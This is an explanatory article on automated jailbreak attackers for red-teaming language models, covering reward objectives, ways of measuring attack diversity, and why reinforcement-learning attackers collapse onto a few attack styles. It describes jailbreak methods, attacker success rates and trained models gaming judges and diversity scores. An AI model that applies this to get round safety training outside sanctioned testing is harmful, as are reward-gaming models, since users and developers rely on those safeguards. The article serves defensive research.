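# Maximum-entropy and diversity objectives for automated jailbreak generation

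## What is an automated jailbreak attacker, and why would a defender want varied attacks?

An automated jailbreak attacker is a program that searches for prompts that get a language model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. Developers run these programs against their own models, ideally before release, so they can fix the weaknesses they find. Most use a second language model, which writes candidate prompts and adjusts according to how well they worked. When success is the only aim, these programs tend to repeat a few kinds of attack, and much research since 2022 has looked at ways to find a wider range.

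### Refusal, jailbreaks and red-teaming

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it toxic. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the later stage of alignment training, in which developers collect human judgements about which responses people prefer, then train the model to produce responses of that kind. The preferred responses are helpful, honest and harmless, and harmlessness includes refusing instructions that could hurt someone.

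Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) gave a violating answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for fewer than 16%, and the two most resistant did so for fewer than 1%. The paper also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so a developer cannot simply train a model to refuse more of everything.

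A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. Peláez-González and colleagues trace jailbreaks to several weaknesses. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, as when a harmful request looks like an educational question. Alignment data also cover far less language than pre-training data, so a model may be able to answer a request in an unusual form without having been trained to refuse it in that form. And some kinds of harmful request appear in the alignment data too rarely for the model to keep refusing when the wording changes.

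Red-teaming uses the same techniques as misuse, for a different purpose. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. Updating the model is what separates red-teaming from an attack. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), a guide from a software-security organisation, likewise ends its eight-phase method with reporting and remediation. The tool is still dangerous if misused. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announces an attacker model of that name, explains that the company therefore keeps the attacker separate from the models it deploys.

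### One turn of the loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) set out the arrangement that most later work shares. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model (the model under test) answers it, and a judge, either a classifier or another language model, scores how harmful the answer is. In the trained version, an algorithm then updates the attacker's parameters to make prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the next round begins. This works without access to the target model's internals.

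In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its attempts, the attacker's *policy* is the probability distribution from which it samples prompts. The *reward* is the number it trains on, usually the judge's score. The target model samples its answers at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore averages the score over several answers to each prompt.

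Recent systems keep this loop and add to it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a tool for testing drafts on the target before it submits a final version, and updates both models after each round. Its jailbreak judge scores how close an answer comes to a maximally harmful one. Prompts don't count as successes if they already contain the forbidden content and merely ask for a translation or similar change, or if no plausible user conversation would include them. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as well.

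This loop depends on the judge. Perez and colleagues point out that a judge with many false alarms is still usable if people check what it flags, but if the judge misses some kind of harm, the test won't reveal any failures of that kind.

Researchers usually summarize a run by its *attack success rate*, the share of generated attacks that the judge counts as successful. Wallace and colleagues instead use the term for the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, a figure that cannot fall as the attacker makes more attempts. Neither measure shows whether the successful attacks resemble one another.

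### What the attacker maximises

Writing $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the target's answer, $\pi$ for the attacker's policy and $p$ for the target model, the basic training objective, as Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) state it in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (here without the instructions that the attacker model itself receives), is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

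The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers to the attacker's prompts. The second is a penalty for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen language model that writes ordinary text and is often a copy of the attacker before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$ over the attacker's own prompts. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the attacker often writes things the reference model would almost never write. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

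Researchers give two reasons for the KL penalty. Hong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use it to keep prompts close to natural language, since gibberish has a tiny probability under the reference model and is therefore penalized heavily. Perez and colleagues added it to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward prompt. The same term serves both purposes, which makes $\beta$ hard to set. A high value keeps the attacker varied and fluent, but also keeps it close to a reference model that was never good at attacking.

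The standard measure of how spread out a policy is, whatever its reward, is *entropy*. For a policy that assigns probability $\pi(x)$ to each prompt, it is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_x \pi(x)\log_2 \pi(x),$$

measured in bits. Suppose an attacker can write only two prompts, A and B, and both always succeed. If it writes each half the time, its entropy is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. If it writes A nine times in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. If it always writes A, the entropy is zero, because nothing about the next prompt is uncertain. The expected reward is the same in all three cases, so the reward term gives the attacker no reason to keep B. The KL penalty does give one here, provided that the reference model would write A and B equally often: always writing A then costs $\beta$ times one bit, and an even split costs nothing.

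High entropy does not guarantee the variety a tester wants. An attacker that chose evenly among a thousand rewordings of one role-play scenario would have an entropy of almost 10 bits, but it would still be using one idea. It therefore helps to distinguish attack styles from modes. An *attack style* is a kind of attack as a person would name it, such as role-play or switching languages. A *mode* is a region of similar prompts that all earn high reward. One style may contain many modes. For example, role-play prompts built around a novel and role-play prompts built around a job interview could form separate regions, with unsuccessful prompts between them. *Mode collapse* occurs when a policy narrows to one or a few modes even though others also earn reward.

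### Three families of search

An older alternative to training an attacker model is to optimise one prompt at a time. The program starts from some text and changes it step by step until the target model complies. It may use gradients (which show how small changes to the input would alter the output, and require access to the target's parameters), a genetic algorithm, or a helper model that rewrites the prompt after each failure. Lee and colleagues object to the amount of computation, since the search starts again for every new prompt. Gradient methods also tend to produce strings that no user would type. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) consider such strings useful for finding the limits of a model's robustness, but less useful for training it against realistic attacks. They also cite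 work in which attacks learned on open models worked on commercial ones to a non-trivial degree, while Lee and colleagues cite a later study in which such transfer failed.

By contrast, an attacker model takes a lot of compute to train, but afterwards it can generate each new prompt in a single pass. The objective above trains this kind of attacker, as do most of the changes to it that aim at variety, including entropy terms, rewards for novelty, and generative flow networks. Generative flow networks sample prompts in proportion to their reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the highest reward.

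The remaining family of methods evolves a pool of prompts. The program keeps an archive of attacks, picks one, has a language model mutate it, and stores the result if it does better than what the archive already holds. In the version known as MAP-Elites, the archive is a grid whose axes the designer chooses, such as attack style and type of harm. Each cell keeps its best prompt, so the archive stays varied. *T-MAP* (2026) applies this to agents, which are models that act through software tools, and scores whether the agent's chain of actions achieves the harmful goal. According to *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), the evolutionary approach often produces too few highly harmful attacks because it relies on frozen language models to mutate the prompts.

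The families overlap and do not cover every method. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) searches over small programs that generate attacks, and a coding agent edits the program after each round of scoring. On target models held out from development, its average attack success rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method.

### From human testers to a trained attacker

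Before 2022, people found most of these failures by hand. The public Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, for example, held about 5,000 conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic later collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and the researchers used those choices to train a model that scores harmlessness. Human effort was concentrated too, with about 50 of the workers producing roughly 80% of the attacks.

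Perez and colleagues, working mainly at DeepMind, had replaced the human writer a few months earlier. Their target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and another copy of Gopher wrote the questions. They compared four ways of producing them:

- With a one-line instruction and no training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. That was already more than 18,000 failures.
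- Placing some of those questions in the instruction as examples, with a bias towards the ones that had worked, raised the rate and kept about the same variety.
- Fine-tuning on the successful questions gave a similar rate with less variety.
- Reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty they tried drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

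With a stronger penalty, the trained attacker roughly matched the human-written questions in both difficulty and variety. It also found failures the humans had missed. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human dataset. The chatbot's good behaviour came from a hand-written introduction placed before each conversation, not training to refuse, and the harm tested was offensive language, so these rates are not jailbreak rates in the modern sense.

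Automated attackers have since become far stronger. OpenAI reports that in a 2026 comparison on prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Companies still pay people to look for them. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the firm reopened its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance with universities and regional experts.

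### The defender's case for breadth

A defender has to worry about every prompt that works, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one. The thousandth success with the same trick is therefore of very little use to the defender.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a simple inequality to show that a test covering only some attack styles can overestimate a model's robustness. The paper is about prompt injection, but the argument also applies to jailbreaks. Let $r_c$ be the share of attacks of style $c$ that a model withstands when the attacker does its best within that style. The model's overall robustness is the lowest of these shares, $\min_c r_c$. A test that covers only some styles takes the minimum over a smaller set, which can never be lower than the minimum over all styles. Suppose a model withstands 90% of role-play attacks but only 40% of attacks that switch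 language. A test made up entirely of role-play attacks, however ingenious, would give a figure of 90%, and more attempts would not correct the error because the test leaves out language switching.

A defender also wants attacks that request different kinds of harm. Beutel and colleagues observe that a model that refuses to explain how to hijack a car may still explain how to launder money, so they vary the attacker's goals separately from its tactics.

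Varied attacks are also useful for *safety tuning*, further training in which the target model learns to refuse the prompts that got through. If those prompts all share a pattern, the model can learn to recognise that pattern and remain vulnerable to other attacks. Wallace and colleagues add that a developer can use a lot of computing power to train against one attacker with many styles, but would have to build many attackers if each had only one style.

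A defender wants attacks that work as well as differ from one another. Variety alone is not enough, since the untrained attacker in the Gopher experiment wrote varied questions but more than 96% of them failed. Beutel and colleagues judge that earlier methods usually achieved either variety or success, but not both. They also concede that diversity is hard to define, because two prompts can share almost no words and still rely on the same trick.

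## How is the variety of a set of attacks measured?

Researchers measure variety by comparing the wording of prompts, comparing their meaning, or sorting them into attack styles. Which of two attackers produces the more varied attacks can depend on the method used. The result also depends on which attacks the researchers include.

### Which attacks to include

Random strings of words would score as highly varied, so a measure of variety is informative only when it is limited to attacks that worked. Hong and colleagues, for example, discard every prompt whose answer falls below a toxicity threshold before computing variety scores.

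Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *CoFiBreak* that a variety score that includes failed attempts can rise even as the attacker becomes less successful. Their attacker normally earns an extra reward for variety only on attacks that are already effective. When they removed that condition in a test on 30 harmful requests, the attacker's variety score, which covered failed attempts too, rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but its success rate on a single attempt fell from 67% to 41%.

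Restricting the measure to successes does not remove all useless variety. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model rewarded for correct answers to school mathematics problems and for varied responses. It learned to add random text after the correct answer, which raised its variety score without reducing its reward for correctness. When the researchers counted variety only to the extent that the response resembled the question, the model switched to filler that looked related. An attacker could similarly add different irrelevant endings to one working prompt, and every version would count as a success.

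The number of successes also affects how many styles are counted, because an attacker with 900 successes has had more chances to show a new style than one with 80. Song and colleagues correct for this with rarefaction, a method ecologists use to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. They shuffle each attacker's successes 80 times and average the number of distinct styles among the first n, so that they can compare attackers at the same n.

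### Word overlap

Self-BLEU, the oldest of these measures, is the average BLEU score of each prompt against the other prompts in the set. BLEU is the share of a text's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in a set of reference texts, with a correction for length. A high Self-BLEU means the prompts repeat each other's wording, so papers often report 1 minus Self-BLEU as a diversity score.

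The harmless prompt "write a story about a locked door" contains six pairs of neighbouring words. "Write a story about a lost dog" contains four of them, an overlap of 0.67. "Compose some tale concerning one sealed entrance" contains none, although it asks for the same thing as the first prompt. An attacker that rewords a single idea would therefore count as varied under Self-BLEU.

The result depends on *n*. Hong and colleagues average over runs of two to five words. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses single words, so common words count as overlap and word order makes no difference. The paper keeps this as its main diversity score so that its results can be compared with earlier work. A larger set also tends to look more repetitive, because each extra prompt is another place where a phrase might recur.

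### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For $n$ attacks $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with embeddings $\phi(x_i)$, the mean pairwise distance is

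$$D = 1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\big).$$

Hong and colleagues report this measure alongside Self-BLEU because it reflects meaning as well as wording. The two prompts about a door should score as similar, even though they share no word pairs.

Attack Diversity Retention turns the distance into a before-and-after comparison. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, introduced it to track how much variety an attacker keeps during training. Let $d_b$ be the mean distance between the attacks written for one harmful request $b$. Then

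$$\mathrm{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of it. Because the measure is relative, an attacker that was repetitive from the start can still score 1.

The ratio also covers failed attacks if they are of reasonable length and do not open with a refusal. Tava therefore requires evidence that the attacker has become more successful before counting a low value as a loss of diversity. The measured distance also tends to be smaller between longer prompts. Among the untrained attackers' prompts, the mean distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest. An attacker that learns to write longer prompts may thus appear to lose variety even if its ideas have not changed, and the loss Tava measured was smaller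 when the comparison matched prompts by length.

### Unique attacks

A mean distance doesn't show how the attacks are grouped, so Kwon and colleagues also count *unique attacks*, the number of clusters among the successful prompts. They use greedy clustering, which typically goes through the attacks one at a time, adding each to an existing cluster if it is similar enough and otherwise starting a new one. Their similarity threshold is 0.7.

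The two measures can rank the same sets in opposite order. For example, one attacker might produce ten successful attacks in two clusters of five, with a distance of 0.1 between attacks in the same cluster and 0.9 between attacks in different clusters. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are in the same cluster and 25 are in different clusters, so the mean distance is (20 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.9) / 45, or about 0.54. Another attacker might produce ten attacks that are all 0.5 apart, which gives a lower mean distance of 0.5.

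| Set of ten attacks | Mean distance | Unique attacks, threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tight clusters of five | 0.54 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| All 0.5 apart | 0.50 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The clustered set is slightly more varied by mean distance, but at a threshold of 0.7 it contains only two unique attacks, against ten in the other set. The two measures can also rank real attackers differently. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, the attacker with the most unique attacks (134) had a mean distance of 0.48, while another with 75 unique attacks had a mean distance of 0.80.

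The table also shows that the ranking depends on the threshold. The clustered set has the higher count at 0.4, but the two sets tie at 0.95. No threshold is correct in general, because a low one merges attacks that rely on different ideas and a high one counts rewordings as separate discoveries. Tava treats prompts as near-duplicates only above a similarity of 0.95, and notes that paraphrases of one template can fall below that cutoff. A count is more trustworthy if the ranking of attackers stays the same across a range of thresholds.

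The number of clusters also depends on the clustering method. Kwon and colleagues took 79 successful prompts from the attacker Jailbreak-R1 and found 78 clusters with greedy clustering but only 8 with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and can leave out isolated points. The greedy count is closer to what a defender needs because it includes weaknesses that turned up only once. HDBSCAN better indicates how many regions the attacker returned to repeatedly.

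*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) clusters the embeddings after mapping them to two dimensions. Such maps keep close neighbours together but distort larger distances, so they are better for illustrating collapse than for measuring it. The paper also reports how improbable the attacks are under the model the attacker started from. Improbable text may reflect a new idea, but it may also be gibberish.

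### Coverage and entropy over attack styles

Another approach is to decide in advance which differences matter. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 14 risk types and 11 attack styles, which gives 154 cells. A safety classifier assigns each prompt a risk type, and a language model assigns it a style. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain at least one prompt.

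A cell counts as covered even if its best prompt barely works, so coverage needs to be paired with a measure of success. The researchers also report a QD-Score, which adds up the highest harm score, from 0 to 1, in each cell. Against the target model Gemma-2-9B, the unmodified benchmark prompts covered 12% of the grid, or about 18 cells, but their QD-Score was 2.2, an average of only about 0.12 per covered cell.

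Coverage also doesn't reflect how often the attacker uses each style. Entropy over style labels does, using the formula from the previous section with style shares in place of prompt probabilities. Suppose an attacker uses four styles, one for 85% of its successes and the others for 5% each. It covers all four, but its entropy is 0.85 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even split. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of styles, here about 1.8. Tava divides the entropy by its maximum, so an even spread over all the labels scores 1.

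Both measures are limited by the list of styles. If the list has a single entry for role-play, an attacker that finds ten separate role-play modes is credited with only one. A style missing from the list can appear in the results only as "Other". Tava includes an "Other" label alongside seven named styles, but every successful attack in the tabulated samples matched one of the seven. This may mean that the list was complete or that attacks were matched to styles too loosely.

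A single label per attack also hides combinations of styles. Song and colleagues avoid this by labelling each turn of a conversation and allowing several labels per turn, from a list of 397 fine-grained styles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of labels could change the scores and the size of the cells.

The labels can be wrong too. Tava assigned them with the same embedding model that supplied the distances, so the labels and distances are not independent evidence, and no human checked the labels. Wang and colleagues tested their labels by having a different language model assign the styles again. The QD-Scores of the three attackers they compared fell by 2% to 14%, but the attackers' ranking stayed the same.

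### The objection to embedding distance

Wang and colleagues chose a grid because they think two prompts can be far apart in embedding space without using different attack styles or exposing different risks. An attacker rewarded for embedding distance could therefore leave much of the grid empty.

Song and colleagues' measurements support this objection's point about style. They compared prompts for 50 harmful requests, using two embedding models and two lists of styles. Prompts with the same request and the same style had an average similarity of about 0.7. Changing the style lowered the average by 0.07 to 0.13, whereas changing the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. Embedding distance thus mostly reflects the request, which the tester often supplies.

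The mean embedding distance across all of an attacker's prompts can make a repetitive attacker look varied, because the prompts are written for different requests. Song and colleagues ran an attacker called ADV-LLM on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, and found a mean distance of 0.305. They then removed the information in the embeddings that would let a linear classifier identify the request. The distance fell to 0.004, so nearly all of the apparent variety came from the list of requests.

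Measures of variety can control for the topic of the attacks. *PLAGUE* (2025) holds the topic fixed by comparing only successful attacks on the same harmful request, and Attack Diversity Retention also compares attacks within a single request. An earlier paper, also called *PersonaTeaming* (2025), measures the variety of the changes that turned each starting prompt into a successful attack, which should reduce the influence of the starting topic.

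Unlike grids, embeddings do not require a list of styles, so they can pick up an attack that nobody has named or separate two modes within one style. They also respond strongly to topic, which may be useful to a defender who wants to test many types of harm.

The objection is therefore convincing against embedding distances pooled across many requests, but weaker against distances within one request. Even within one request, a large distance can come from wording or length, so it doesn't establish that the styles differ. Reporting both grids and embeddings is useful because they miss different things.

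Researchers should also choose which version of a measure to use before they see the results. Song and colleagues make a strong case for correcting the distance across requests, but on AdvBench their own attacker tied for fifth of ten without the correction and came first with it.

### When judge errors look like discoveries

If the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the prompt counts as a success. A prompt that triggers this error in an unusual way may also differ from the genuine attacks, so it can start a new cluster or fill an empty cell. A search for variety can therefore collect false successes along with genuine attacks.

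Kwon and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by scoring attacks with a second safety classifier. The number of unique attacks from Jailbreak-R1 fell from 75 to 23, so most of the 75 depended on the choice of judge. The test does not establish which classifier was right.

Training can make the problem worse, because the attacker learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies this in mathematics, where an answer key exposes the judge's errors. In one test, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer without the usual box around it. The model in training began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, not seeded with the pattern, wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. In the first model, training amplified an error that the model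 already produced often enough to be rewarded.

Jailbreak tests usually have no answer key. The nearest substitutes are a second judge that was not used in training and a person who reads examples from each cluster or cell.

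## Why does a search for successful attacks settle on a few styles?

An attacker model trained only on success earns no more reward for varied attacks than for repeating one that works, and the usual training methods reinforce whatever it already writes most often. Searches that improve one prompt at a time have no trained policy that could collapse onto a few attacks, but they also produce similar attacks because they keep only the changes that score best at each step.

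### Why one prompt can be the best policy

Without the KL penalty, the attacker's objective is just the expected reward,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is the judge's average score for the target's answers to prompt $x$. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities: moving a hundredth of the probability from one prompt to another changes it by a hundredth of the difference between their rewards, whatever the attacker does with the rest. It is also a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the highest single reward. An attacker that writes only the highest-scoring prompt therefore does at least as well as any other attacker. If no other prompt matches that reward, every other policy does worse.

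Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, made this argument for language models in general. They stress that the narrowing would happen even with a thorough search and an accurate reward. An attacker that had tried every possible prompt, with a perfect judge, would still maximise its expected reward by writing the same prompt every time.

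Ties are common because many judges give 1 for success and 0 for failure. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every policy that always succeeds then earns the same expected reward. The objective permits collapse but does not require it, so whether collapse happens depends on the training method.

A KL penalty breaks such ties, but a weak one leaves little variety when rewards differ. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out how often the ideal policy $\pi^*$ would produce one output relative to another:

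$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x_1)-R(x_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the reference model writes two prompts equally often, and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8. If the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal attacker writes the first prompt 2.7 times as often as the second. The factor rises to about 22,000 at 0.01 and exceeds $10^{43}$ at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. The 0.1 gap in reward may be only noise in the judge's scores, yet at the two smaller weights it would nearly eliminate the second prompt.

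When two prompts earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the ideal attacker writes them in the same ratio as the reference model. If the reference model writes one 15 times as often as the other, so does the ideal attacker, for any value of $\beta$. The penalty can preserve a rare style that works as well as a common one, but it never makes the rare style more frequent relative to the common one.

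With success-or-failure rewards, the ideal attacker is still fairly varied. As $\beta$ approaches zero, its policy becomes the reference model restricted to prompts that succeed. Dymetman argues that real training tends to miss this ideal because a real model can only approximate it. In the paper's example, three of five possible outputs are successful. One policy spreads its probability much as the ideal does but fails 7% of the time, while another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and fails 2% of the time. The concentrated policy scores higher once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, because the penalty for concentration is then smaller than the gain in success.

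### How training reinforces the commonest attacks

Training moves an attacker toward its best policy in small steps, and each step depends on how often the attacker already writes each kind of prompt.

This is easiest to see if the attacker chooses from a fixed list of styles. Each style $i$ has a parameter $\theta_i$, and the attacker chooses it with probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

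This formula, known as the softmax, turns any set of numbers into probabilities. A policy-gradient method, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, moves each parameter in the direction that raises the expected reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the size of the push on each parameter when the gradient is exact:

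$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\,\big(R_i-\bar R\big),\qquad \bar R=\sum_j\pi_jR_j.$$

The term in brackets is the style's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the attacker's current average reward. The factor $\pi_i$ appears because the attacker learns from a style only when it samples that style.

Suppose role-play earns a reward of 0.9, switching languages earns 0.8, and the attacker uses each half the time. The average reward is 0.85. The push on role-play is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the push on language switching is 0.5 × (−0.05) = −0.025. Training therefore makes language switching less likely, even though it works well, because its reward is below average. If each update adds the push to that style's parameter, role-play reaches a 90% share after about 66 updates and 99% after about 540. The pushes weaken as role-play takes over, so the narrowing slows but does not reverse.

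Suppose the attacker also has a third style that always succeeds but that it uses for only one prompt in a thousand. This style's advantage is 0.15, three times that of role-play, but its push is only 0.001 × 0.15 = 0.00015, less than a hundredth of the push on role-play. The best of the three styles therefore loses ground to role-play at first. An attacker that samples 100 prompts per update would also miss this style in about 90% of updates.

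Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a rich-get-richer loop. They show that the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their pushes, so a common option can pull away from a less common one that works equally well. Suppose an attacker uses role-play 30% of the time and language switching 20%, both always succeed, and the other half of its prompts fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the pushes are 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 for role-play and 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10 for language switching. Role-play moves further ahead although neither works better, and the gap widens more slowly as the failures disappear.

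They overstate the case when they conclude that collapse is unavoidable and that the option with the largest initial push will win. If every option earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the exact gradient, so only sampling randomness can make the policy drift. Mei and colleagues also prove that with exact gradients, the policy always converges to the best option eventually, however rare it was at first. In the three-style example, role-play's advantage shrinks towards zero as it takes over and the average reward approaches 0.9, while the rare style's advantage stays close to 0.1.

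The wait may be very long, though. The proof's bound on the time grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability that the best option reaches during training, so a style ten times rarer could take a hundred times as long. Real attackers also learn from samples and may stop drawing the rare style. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, a 2021 paper, shows that some policy-gradient methods can put too much probability on an inferior option for this reason.

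Sinha and colleagues observed the collapse on a square grid with four equally rewarding regions. Under standard training, the policy put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy term to encourage exploration. When they divided each reward by how often the policy had reached the same outcome, it covered all four. Applying this correction to attacks would require a rule for which prompts count as the same outcome, since an attacker rarely writes exactly the same prompt twice.

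The softmax formula is a simplification, because a real attacker model has no separate parameter for each style. An update that makes one role-play prompt more likely usually makes similar prompts more likely too. Evidence from trained models is still consistent with the formula. Lee and colleagues saw an attacker collapse when trained with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, in models trained on planning tasks, variety kept falling without a KL penalty, and that a penalty preserved some variety but reduced accuracy.

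Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that the attackers in their own experiments became repetitive because training reinforces the few successes it finds first. They add that neither the reward nor the KL penalty gives an attacker credit for a prompt it has not written before. A policy can therefore stay quite random and still keep producing the same few successful prompts.

### When every attack in a group succeeds

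Several recent attackers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. For each harmful request, the attacker writes a group of $G$ attacks. The method then turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

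If all 16 attacks in a group succeed, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The group then doesn't update the attacker, except through any KL penalty. This is true whether the group contains 16 different ideas or 16 rewordings of one idea. Once an attacker has collapsed onto a reliable trick, the reward therefore does nothing to make its attacks diverse again.

A group in which every attack fails is equally uninformative. If each attack succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all the rewards in a group are the same is

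$$p^G+(1-p)^G,$$

as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) sets out. For groups of 16, this is about 0.003% when half of all attacks succeed, 44% when 95% succeed and 85% when 99% succeed. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models on mathematics problems and found that 28% to 45% of training batches had this problem. The usual loss and accuracy curves gave no sign of it.

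Groups with both successes and failures do provide a signal, but it reflects only whether each attempt succeeded. In a group of 15 successes and one failure, each success has an advantage of about +0.26 and the failure about −3.9. If the failure was the attacker's only attempt at an unfamiliar style, the update discourages that attempt much more strongly than it encourages any one success. *DSDR* (2026), a paper on reasoning tasks, restores a signal in all-success groups by adding a reward bonus for correct answers that differ from the others.

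In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with GRPO while also training the target model to resist it. The attacker became highly effective but settled on a narrow set of framings, and two methods meant to preserve entropy did not solve the problem.

### Three attackers that narrowed as they improved

Tava set out to reproduce this narrowing, using a criterion fixed before training. The attacker model was Qwen2.5-14B and the target model was the smaller Phi-4-mini. In each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier gave an attack a reward of 1 if the target's answer was harmful and 0 otherwise. The attacker received no list of styles to try and no reward for variety.

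The target model also trained after every two attacker updates, on successful attacks to prefer a short refusal and on harmless requests to keep answering. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

Tava measured the attacker's progress on 26 other requests, using the original Phi-4-mini as the target so that changes in the target would not affect the results. The main measure was Attack Diversity Retention, the share of the attacker's original spread that remains. A run met the criterion only if the whole 95% confidence interval for this share was below 0.75 and the attacker's first-attempt success rate rose by at least 10 percentage points. Other conditions excluded runs in which the attacker wrote too many invalid prompts or the target began refusing harmless requests.

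| Run | Retention after 8 updates | After 16 updates | After 24 updates (95% interval) | First-attempt success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0% → 77% |

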